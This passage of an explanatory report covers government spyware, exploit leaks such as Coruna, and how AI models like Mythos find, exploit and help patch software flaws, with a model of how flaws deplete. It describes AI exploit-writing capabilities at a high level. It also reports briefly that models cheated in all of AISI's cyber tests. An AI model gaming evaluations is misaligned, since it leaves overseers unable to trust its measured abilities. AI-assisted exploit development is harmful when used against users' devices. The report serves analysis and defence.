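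German police hack far less often, at least by their own narrower definition. Courts authorised the hacking of devices 109 times in 2022, up from 55 in 2021, according to heise online's *Surveillance*. In 2023 they ordered 104 source interceptions, but police carried out only 62, according to a state parliament member's question printed in Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Antwort der Landesregierung auf die Kleine Anfrage 7049* (2026). An investigation can end or change course before police act on an order, but some of the other 42 may have failed because police had no tool that worked on the phone. *Einsatz von Staatstrojanern zur Strafverfolgung* (von Heusinger and Cramme-Hill, 2026) lists nine source interceptions and one online search for the state of Rhineland-Palatinate in 2024. Germany's intelligence services report their hacking only to oversight bodies that work largely in secret.

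Outsiders cannot tell which spyware US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses. ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024. The Biden administration soon paused it to check whether it complied with the executive order, the Trump administration revived it in August 2025, and a procurement notice closed it out in January 2026. On 1 April, ICE's acting director told members of Congress that he had approved the use of spyware against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers, but he did not name the tool. In May, the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon. Joffe-Block (2026) reported for NPR that a lawyer suing for the records responded by asking which company's spyware ICE uses, if not Paragon's.

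The documents released so far do not answer her question. 404 Media's *We sued ICE to get its spyware contract* describes a contract with almost everything of interest, including its objectives, blacked out. After his staff had spent more than seven months requesting a briefing, Peters asked ICE in July how many times it had used Graphite and against whom.

### Abuse and leaks

Governments have repeatedly used commercial spyware against people who were neither terrorists nor serious criminals. Researchers have linked NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to the phones of activists, journalists, and people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the Washington Post contributor whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018. The US Commerce Department put NSO Group on a trade blacklist in 2021. Paragon presented itself as a more ethical supplier, but in 2025 WhatsApp found that someone had targeted more than 90 of its users with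 Paragon's spyware. Independent researchers confirmed that the targets included journalists and activists in Italy.

The market has kept growing anyway. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in April 2026 that about 100 countries had access to spyware and similar tools. The American government has become friendlier to the companies that make them. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people connected with the spyware Predator, and a Greek court convicted one of them two months later. NSO has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying in Washington since 2020, according to Michigan Public. It has also told a court that an American agency is reasonably likely to use Pegasus. Demand in the United States may therefore be rising just as Green expects the supply of exploits to fall.

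Exploits can also be sold to buyers they were not meant for. Williams, the Trenchant manager, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that publicly advertises the Russian government as a customer. His employer had meant to sell them only to the United States and selected allies. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stood to receive up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and the company lost $35 million. The broker also agreed to pay him regularly for continued support, presumably because exploits need upkeep after the sale.

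The Coruna exploit kit spread even further. Google first caught parts of it in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected targets. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, Chinese criminals had put it on fake financial websites, where it infected any vulnerable iPhone that visited and searched the phone for cryptocurrency wallets. Google could not tell how the kit had passed between these groups but thought there must be an active second-hand market in exploits.

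The evidence that Coruna began as an American government tool is strong but incomplete. Two former L3Harris employees told the news site TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes Rocky Cole of the security firm iVerify, who said that it cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled other code that researchers had publicly attributed to the US government. But the employees spoke anonymously, and Google's report names no country of origin. Nobody has shown publicly that Williams sold the kit, although he worked for the division that apparently built it. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* notes that it remains unclear how the kit leaked.

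Cole called Coruna the first case he had seen of likely American tools "spinning out of control" in this way. It may be the first involving phones, but the same thing happened with computers in 2017, when hackers used EternalBlue, a stolen National Security Agency exploit for Windows, to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and WannaCry spread through computers without it.

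Criminals now account for most detections of spyware once reserved for governments, according to a security report covered in AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026). A single hack reaches only the device that agents attack, as Bellovin and colleagues correctly argued, but anyone who obtains a leaked exploit can use it against every phone that still has the flaw.

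### Which methods need a zero-day?

Agencies need zero-days mainly for fully updated phones, and this is the access that Green's forecast threatens most directly.

Much hacking works without zero-days. When Google caught a surveillance company's customer using the Coruna hacking kit in February 2025, Apple had already fixed the browser flaw thirteen months earlier, but the customer could still infect people who had not installed the update. Criminals depend on such people too. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) traced more than 480 advertising domains that spread Coruna and related kits between May and November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries. Loading the page behind the advert was enough to infect a vulnerable iPhone. In October, *Researchers uncover new DarkSword spyware variant affecting unpatched iPhones* (Mendes, 2026) reported a new version of DarkSword, another of these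 kits.

More fixes from Apple may make people who don't install them less safe, because attackers can compare a program's old and new versions to find the flaw a patch removed.

Some flaws cannot be patched because they are in code that the manufacturer writes permanently into the chip. One such flaw, checkm8, which a researcher published in 2019, affects every iPhone from the 4S to the X. *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge ordered another "unpatchable" iPhone exploit offline after a lawsuit accused a researcher of stealing trade secrets. An AI model could find such a flaw before the chip goes into production, but afterwards the only complete fix is to replace the phone.

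Police who have seized a phone can also wait for someone to find a flaw in its software. If they keep the phone off the network, it can't install updates, so an unlocking tool may be able to exploit a flaw found a year later, even if Apple has already fixed it for everyone else. The automatic restart makes this harder, because most of the data on the phone will be encrypted again by then. Still, each old flaw that AI finds could give police a new way into phones they already hold.

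## How good is AI at finding and fixing software flaws?

Green's forecast depends on AI removing flaws from the devices people carry. For that to happen, someone has to find each flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix, and the device has to install it. During 2026 AI made finding flaws much faster and cheaper. A few large companies now fix them much faster too, but many volunteer-run projects can't keep up with the reports they receive. A finished fix can still take weeks to reach users.

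### How a model searches for flaws

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described how Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that the company announced on 7 April. They put a program and its source code into a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The search then went roughly like this:

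1. The model scores each file in the program from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants scores 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet scores 5.
2. Many copies of the model start work in parallel, each on a different file, beginning with the highest scores.
3. Each copy reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that the program never checks the length of a message.
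4. It runs the program to test the hypothesis. If nothing goes wrong, it revises the hypothesis or adds debugging code to see what happened.
5. If it finds a flaw, it writes a report with an exploit that demonstrates the problem and instructions for repeating the result.
6. A fresh copy of the model reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and serious enough to matter.

People check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the software's maker. A model can also draft the patch, as Google's models now do for most flaws in the Chrome browser.

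Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues described are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory that belongs to it. These are easy to confirm because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects them whenever they happen. Anthropic's researchers sent Mozilla 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in its Firefox browser, and all of them were real. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect mistakes in a program's logic, but the models find those too. For example, Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard (2026) lists a flaw that let an intruder bypass the login of Rocket.Chat, a workplace messaging program, and gain an administrator's powers.

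Judging a flaw's severity has proved harder than confirming that it exists. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on a larger sample of 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical and that reviewers had examined by late May. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% deserved one of those two ratings.

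Before AI models could find flaws, the main automatic method was fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of randomly generated inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing requires little knowledge of how the program works, so it can miss a mistake that only a very unusual input would trigger. FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs, yet Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in it.

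FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table can't hold a number above 65,535, and the programmers used that number to mark positions that belong to no slice. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535, because the count starts at zero. FFmpeg then mistakes a position that doesn't exist for part of that slice and writes outside its memory. Real videos use only a few slices per frame, so random variations on them would almost never contain enough to cause a crash, but a reader of the code can work out the number needed.

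Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily turn this flaw into a working exploit, so it is better evidence of the model's skill at reading code than of danger to users. In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team wrote that fuzzing is still especially good at finding flaws that arise when distant parts of the browser interact.

The model's most striking find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD keeps a list of the stretches of data that another computer has not yet confirmed receiving. One sequence of steps could crash the machine only if a number was both below one limit and above a higher one, which seems impossible. The model found that OpenBSD never checked where a confirmed stretch began, and that it compared numbers incorrectly when they were about two billion apart. An attacker could send a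 number that passed both tests, and so crash any OpenBSD machine that responded to ordinary internet connections.

The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. That is a small sum for a software company, and also for a criminal group or an intelligence agency.

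### What did the models find in 2026?

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, rather than releasing it to the public, so that they could search important software for flaws before attackers had similar models. The programme, Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'.

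Mozilla gave the clearest comparison between two models. Its engineers used Opus 4.6 to find 22 security flaws, which they fixed in Firefox 148. They then used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 more, which they fixed in Firefox 150, according to the Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

The severity of those 271 flaws is less clear. Mozilla's official notice credited Claude with only three entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so SecurityWeek inferred in *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* that many of the rest were probably minor. The inference is weak, because Mozilla routinely uses a single catalogue entry for a group of memory errors that its own developers handle. Mozilla thought that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the flaws. Mythos added the ability to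 find hundreds of them in a few weeks.

Google's numbers for Chrome are even larger. It fixed 1,072 security flaws in Chrome 149 and 150. Both versions came out in June, and the previous 23 major versions had fixed 1,036 flaws over about two years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years* (2026). The widely repeated claim that Google fixed more flaws in June than in the previous two years is therefore accurate if it refers to when the fixes were released. Chrome 151 fixed 370 more in July, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026).

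Google used other models besides Mythos for this. Early in the year, its engineers had built a system around its own model, Gemini, to search for flaws, and it found one that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. They later let the system use other companies' models too, and gave it the browser's full history of changes and known vulnerabilities. By March, Google had also received more reports from outside than in all of 2025. Some of the 1,072 fixes therefore came from outsiders' searches.

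The results were much less impressive for curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on an enormous number of devices. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a blog post by curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg. Stenberg, who had spent the start of the year complaining about worthless AI-written bug reports, called Anthropic's launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". He saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced kinds of flaws than earlier tools did.

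*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offered an explanation for this. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners, which had probably found most of what Mythos could have found. If so, the result shows how good the earlier models already were. It may also mean that curl has few serious flaws left, though one program is too little evidence to tell whether software in general is running out of them.

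Epoch AI applied the same reasoning to the surge of discoveries elsewhere. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of published vulnerabilities of high or critical severity was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing gave companies a large search budget as well as a new model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The comparison between the two Firefox searches has this weakness too. The cause hardly matters for Green's forecast, because companies can keep spending, but it matters more for judging how much finding flaws depends on access to the best models.

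The evidence for a leap is much stronger for writing exploits. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview flaws that Mozilla had already fixed and asked them to attack the old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. This test left out the browser's sandbox, but in another case Mythos chained four flaws and escaped the sandbox as well. Mythos took less than a day and under $2,000 to build one Linux exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine.

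Mythos Preview found a memory error in a program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Epoch AI combined the results of about 15 tests, mostly of exploit-writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

Skill at writing exploits helps defenders as well as attackers. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so engineers don't have to check whether it's a false alarm.

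### How widely has the ability spread?

Within a month of Mythos's announcement, OpenAI had a model that could do some of the same things. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. One simulation, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it in three of ten attempts as well.

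Mythos soon moved ahead of GPT-5.5 again. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Some people who called the two models equal were comparing GPT-5.5 with the earlier version of Mythos.

These simulations are easier than most real attacks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. In July AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber ability. Breaking into a poorly protected office network is also weak evidence that a model could find a new way into a fully updated iPhone.

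Anthropic introduced a newer model, Mythos 5, in June, and Epoch AI judged it modestly better than Mythos Preview. On one test of complete attacks, it succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview and 17% for Claude Opus 4.8. The people who found October's PHP flaw used another newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Skilled people can also do a lot with less capable models. In April Microsoft credited the researcher Joe Desimone with finding five flaws, each of which let someone with limited access to a computer gain more. The Stack's *Patch Tuesday's a monster* (2026) reported his remark that he had found them all with AI, but not with Mythos. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. Recognising a flaw once someone has pointed to the right place in the code is easier than finding it.

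The ability spreads furthest through open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. Their developers can't watch how people use them or cut anyone off. Uren (2026) argued in June that these models had closed the gap and made the debate over access to Mythos moot. Measurements since then have found that a gap remains:

- In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.
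- In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

The two groups used different tests, so the higher October figure does not show that the gap is growing again. If a lag of six to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable model would be available for anyone to download by about November 2026. It might take longer, because Mythos was unusually advanced for its time. Either way, software companies get a head start of months to fix the flaws that the best models can find.

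### Who fixes the flaws?

Google has automated much of the work of repairing its own code. When someone reports a flaw in Chrome, an automated system discards spam and duplicates, reproduces the problem, estimates its severity and assigns it to the right engineer. This used to take a person between five minutes and half an hour or more per report. One AI agent then writes several possible fixes and another criticises them, in a loop that resembles an ordinary code review. Further agents write tests to check that the fix works on every kind of computer Chrome supports. A developer then reviews the result.

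These precautions matter because a patch can stop one crash without fixing the underlying mistake, break a feature that people rely on, or introduce a new vulnerability. Google reports that the tests alone can save weeks of a developer's time, but it doesn't say how many AI-written fixes its developers reject or later have to redo. Its results are therefore good evidence that AI speeds up fixing, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the patches.

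Green's forecast also requires keeping new flaws out of software, and Google uses AI to do this for Chrome. Google's models scan every code change, and in May they blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities before release, including at least one critical one.

Other companies have had some success fixing their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning and repair tool for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic said progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. An outsider who finds a flaw there has to report it privately and wait for a maintainer, often a volunteer, to have time to fix it.

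Anthropic's dashboard shows how many of the models' findings in open-source software had got through each stage by 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---:|
| The models suspected a flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

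Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The firms did not review these reports first, so some may be false alarms. The firms had confirmed thousands of other findings that nobody had yet reported.

By November, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In May, when Anthropic counted only the more serious flaws, they had fixed 75 of 530, or about one in seven. Anthropic said the May figure was low because most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many had too much to do. Many of the reports counted in November were recent too, but the 90 days had run out for the earliest ones, so overwork probably explains more of the delay than it did in May.

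The low number of fixes made some people suspicious of the programme. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check the details against it. A fingerprint can show that Anthropic has not altered its description of a flaw, but it cannot show whether the flaw was serious. The security company VulnCheck examined these records after five months and found many apparent discrepancies, though it still called AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding vulnerabilities.

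Even accurate reports can burden maintainers. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. On average, a serious flaw that Mythos found took two weeks to patch. In another blog post, Stenberg described the problem in a batch of 45 AI findings in curl. Forty-one identified real problems, but most were trivial and no user had ever run into them. Eleven were still waiting for a fix when he wrote, and he was considering whether to keep taking part.

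Money and shared staff may help with this. Google and other donors gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source maintainers. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

Microsoft fell behind on fixing flaws despite having far more money than any volunteer project. ProPublica obtained a recording of a mid-May meeting where managers discussed what Mythos had found, including the 231 serious SharePoint flaws from April. About 50 employees had access to the model. Hans Andersen, an engineering manager, begged them to work through April's flaws before 31 May, the date by which he expected the rest of the world to have caught up. The flaws were "not profound and exotic, but they're real", he said, and many were exploitable.

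The company planned to fix the critical SharePoint flaws first and the "important" ones in August, then start on roughly 300 that it rated moderate. Mythos had also found hundreds of critical or important flaws in Teams, Microsoft 365 and Copilot, most of which had no patch by mid-May.

Software companies normally fix minor flaws last, but AI makes this riskier. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that an attacker could chain four minor flaws to do as much damage as one serious flaw. Microsoft replied that it had long taken chaining into account.

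Microsoft has since sharply increased the number of vulnerabilities it fixes each month. It fixed 164 in its April release, more than 200 in June and more than 600 on 14 July, which was easily a record. It said that the volume "will not be plateauing for a bit", but it would not tell ProPublica how many of the flaws discussed in May it had fixed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its backlog is shrinking.

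### How long does a fix take to reach users?

Google estimates that it needs only one or two days to assess, fix and test a flaw in Chrome and release the update, but some flaws take longer. Chrome 151, released in July, fixed a critical flaw that Google had reported on 18 May, at least six weeks earlier.

Attackers can take advantage of part of the delay. Chrome and Firefox are open-source, so anyone can see a fix once developers add it to the public code, which may be weeks before most users receive it. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to work out an exploit from a fix. On 29 October, Epoch AI published a test of GLM 5.3, the successor to one of the open-weight models that AISI had tested. The model turned unreleased Firefox fixes into working exploits for six versions of the browser. The exploits cost about $1,000 each to produce and required only one click from the victim.

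Google is trying to shorten the wait by moving to a new major version of Chrome every two weeks, with security updates every week, and is testing two security updates a week. But an update takes effect only when the user restarts the browser, which people put off because it interrupts their work. Google is developing a way to replace parts of Chrome while it runs, so most updates would not need a restart.

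Chrome is about as favourable a case as there is for Green's forecast, because Google is rich, controls most of the code and can update the browser automatically. But Chrome and related projects also use more than 2,300 pieces of outside software, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form. Google can find a flaw in one of them within hours and is starting to install new versions of them automatically, but it often has to wait for the maintainers to write the fix.

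## Can software run out of exploitable flaws?

In the early 2000s, security researchers debated whether finding and fixing flaws made a program noticeably safer. If flaws are sparse, each fix removes a significant share of those left and makes the next one harder for an attacker to find, whereas fixing one of a dense supply barely reduces their number. Bellovin and colleagues assumed in 2014 that flaws were dense enough for police to report every one they used and still find more. Green's forecast can come true only if flaws in major programs are sparse, or if AI lets companies fix them fast enough to deplete even a dense supply.

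### Sparse or dense?

The best-known sceptic was Eric Rescorla, a security consultant. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), he considered someone who has just discovered a flaw in a popular program. If she reports it, the maker releases a patch, but the announcement also teaches attackers about the flaw, and they break into computers whose owners have not installed the patch. If she keeps quiet, there is no damage unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case the damage is greater, because the attacker can exploit it in secret before everyone else learns about it. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if:

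p × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage

Here p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. If the two kinds of damage were equal, p would have to be more than one half. In software full of flaws, p would be tiny, because an attacker searching for one will almost certainly find a different one.

Undiscovered flaws can't be counted directly, so Rescorla checked whether people found fewer flaws in a release as it got older, as they should if fixes were using up the supply. He saw no clear fall in any of the four operating systems he examined (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). He then grouped flaws from many programs by the year they entered the software, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. He had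 only 39 flaws for FreeBSD, for example, and a moderate decline would be hard to detect in so few.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), replied with better data from OpenBSD, the operating system in which Mythos later found a 27-year-old flaw. They traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, to the versions that introduced them. Most were already in the earliest version they studied, from May 1998. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and only 28 in the second half. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by the end of the period.

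So the supply was shrinking, but slowly. Half of the old flaws in the study took at least 2.6 years to surface. Ozment had predicted faster depletion in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), but he later added a note telling readers to use the slower estimate. The flaw Mythos found was in OpenBSD for most of the period he and Schechter studied, and nobody reported it.

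The number of flaws found can also fall because people have stopped looking. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were searching OpenBSD for flaws or how skilled they were. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) looked for diminishing returns in three open-source projects. In two of them, Mozilla and the web server Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. Something similar happened with the encryption library OpenSSL after Heartbleed, a notorious flaw from 2014. Its developers became far more active and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016, mostly because they were finally looking for them.

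AI has enormously increased the amount of searching for flaws, so the record number found in 2026 doesn't show that software has become worse. A lower number in 2027 will likewise be good news only if companies are still searching as hard.

Later studies measured how long flaws survive. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) examined 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The average flaw lasted about four years overall, but about two in Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, and about seven in OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if a flaw's chance of being discovered in a given year didn't depend on its age.

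Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that fuzzing, the last big advance in automatic searching, had not significantly reduced how long memory errors survive, though they called for more study. Their finding gives reason to doubt that a new tool will find all the remaining flaws. AI models also find flaws that fuzzing is very unlikely to reach, such as the one in FFmpeg.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws from Firefox. Both programs had fewer flaws per line of code as they aged. But the improvement came from repairs to old code, and new code was not reliably safer than the code before it. OpenBSD got slightly worse in one release, partly because its new code contained nine vulnerabilities.

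### A simple model

These findings suggest treating a program's flaws as a pool that fixes drain and new code refills. If f is the share of flaws that developers fix each year and b is the number of new ones they introduce, then:

next year's flaws = (1 − f) × this year's flaws + b

Suppose a program has 1,000 exploitable flaws and gains 100 a year. If developers fix 10% of them each year, the total stays at 1,000. If AI raises that share to 60%, 400 of the original flaws survive the first year, and the 100 new ones bring the total to 500. The total falls to 300 the next year, then declines more and more slowly until it settles near 167, where fixing 60% removes the same number of flaws as are added each year. In general, the total settles at b/f, where b is the number of flaws added each year and f is the fraction fixed each year.

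| Share fixed each year (f) | New flaws each year (b) | After one year | After two years | Long run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 500 | 300 | 167 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 200 | 120 | 111 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 420 | 188 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 120 | 32 | 22 |

Faster fixing accounts for most of the difference in the first two years. After that, the number of new flaws matters more, because even developers who fixed every old flaw each year would have the latest 100 to fix.

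The numbers in the table are illustrative, but the older studies give a rough idea of f before AI. Finding two-thirds of OpenBSD's old flaws in seven and a half years is about 14% a year. An average lifetime of four years implies about 22% a year, and Chromium's two years implies about 39%. All three figures are probably too high for the pool as a whole, because the lifetimes cover only flaws that somebody eventually found, and OpenBSD's two-thirds is a share of an estimated total that may have been too low.

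The model's biggest simplification is to assume that every flaw is equally easy to find. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects AI to clear up the obvious flaws first and leave the subtle ones, which are harder to find and worth more to attackers. He says nobody yet knows how many flaws there are or whether AI can find the obscure ones.

This could matter a great deal to agencies. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 flaws are easy to find and 100 are hard, and each year developers fix 90% of the easy ones but only 5% of the hard ones. If no new flaws appeared, 9 easy flaws and 90 hard ones would remain after two years. The total would have fallen by 90%, but an agency that relied only on hard flaws would have lost about a tenth of them. Agencies probably hold more than their share of hard flaws, since other people tend to find the easy ones.

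### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

The best data on secret flaws comes from a private group of exploit developers whom the research institute RAND nicknamed BUSBY. Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016, treating the group as a stand-in for a government agency. She divided the 14 years into intervals and calculated the share of the group's stockpiled flaws that had become public by the end of each one. The median was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and 5.7% for one-year intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%.

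Ablon also estimated that a zero-day lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public. This figure can't be calculated from the 5.7% annual loss, since a steady loss at that rate would mean an average life of about 17 years. The 5.7% is a median across many intervals. The 6.9 years comes from a survival curve, the method doctors use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. On that curve, a quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, much faster than 5.7% a year.

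People in the zero-day trade have reported even shorter lifespans for exploits. Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells zero-days, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that his exploits lasted about a year on average and never more than three. Exodus also sells to defenders, which may shorten its exploits' lifespans.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates of rediscovery than RAND by studying flaws reported to software makers rather than flaws a group keeps secret. The first version, from July 2017, found that a second party discovered 15% to 20% of flaws within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. In *What You See Is What You Get*, published later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes. The revised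 paper, from October 2017, gives a rate of 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the original report, probably because researchers tend to search the same places at the same time, for instance when a new feature or tool appears. A new AI model gives thousands of people the same tool on the same day. If they use it on the same files, they will often find the same flaws, and rediscovery should rise well above 2017 rates. AI may change the rate very little for flaws that no current model can find.

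Both studies measure how often flaws become known to the public or to the maker. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that critics' main concern is slightly different. A hostile agency that finds the same flaw will also keep it secret, and Ablon called the overlap between rival groups' secret holdings "a big unknown". Public discovery is still the right measure for Green's forecast, because it leads to a patch.

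### Why exploit chains suffer most

Since one patch can disable a whole chain, longer chains have shorter lives. If a chain depends on n flaws, each with the same steady rate of discovery r, and discoveries are independent, then:

average life = 1 / (n × r)

RAND's yearly figure suggests a rate of about 0.06 a year. A single flaw would then last nearly 17 years on average, and a chain of three about 5.6 years. If AI raised the rate tenfold, to 0.6 a year, a single flaw would last 20 months and the chain under seven months. The chain's chance of surviving a full year would fall from about 84% to 17%.

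Even before AI, a chain of three flaws would have lasted only 2.3 years using RAND's average life of 6.9 years for a single flaw, or four months using Brown's figure of one year. Agencies were able to buy phone hacking tools throughout those years, so short-lived chains cannot be enough to end their access as long as sellers can find replacements.

They can also keep spares. Ablon advised attackers to keep a few vulnerabilities for each software package. If a seller had two interchangeable exploits for each link in a three-link chain, the chain's average life at the higher rate would double from about seven months to 14. Most of Coruna's browser exploits were not spares in this sense, because they worked on different versions of iOS.

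Spares cost money, however, and a higher rate of discovery uses them up faster. At a rate of 0.06 per flaw per year, the owner of a three-link chain has to replace a link about once every five and a half years. At 0.6, the owner has to replace one almost twice a year, from a supply of flaws that AI is also reducing.

### How can makers stop new flaws arriving?

Scanning code before release is the most direct way to reduce b. Google already does this for Chrome, but nobody knows how many flaws its scanners miss, and the missed flaws end up in released software. Repairs can add flaws too. Before AI, about 7% of security fixes in open-source projects failed to remove the flaw completely, and nearly 5% damaged the software in some way. The large volume of AI-written code, much of it insecure, also increases b.

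A more reliable method is to make a kind of mistake impossible. Zalewski, who wrote a widely used fuzzer, discussed this in *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. One example was cross-site scripting, a once-common flaw that lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers through a website they trust. Such flaws are now hard to find on google.com because Google changed how its developers write web pages.

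Memory-safe languages do the same for memory errors, the most common type of flaw in Shi and colleagues' Firefox data. Older languages such as C and C++ leave it to the programmer to make sure that a program stays within its own memory, while a memory-safe language such as Rust enforces this almost everywhere.

Android provides the best measurements. In 2019, when most of its new code was still in C and C++, it had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities, 76% of its total. Google then moved most new development to safer languages, and by 2022 the number had fallen to 85. In 2025 memory-safety vulnerabilities made up less than 20% of Android's total, and Google reported that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many of them per line as its C and C++ code.

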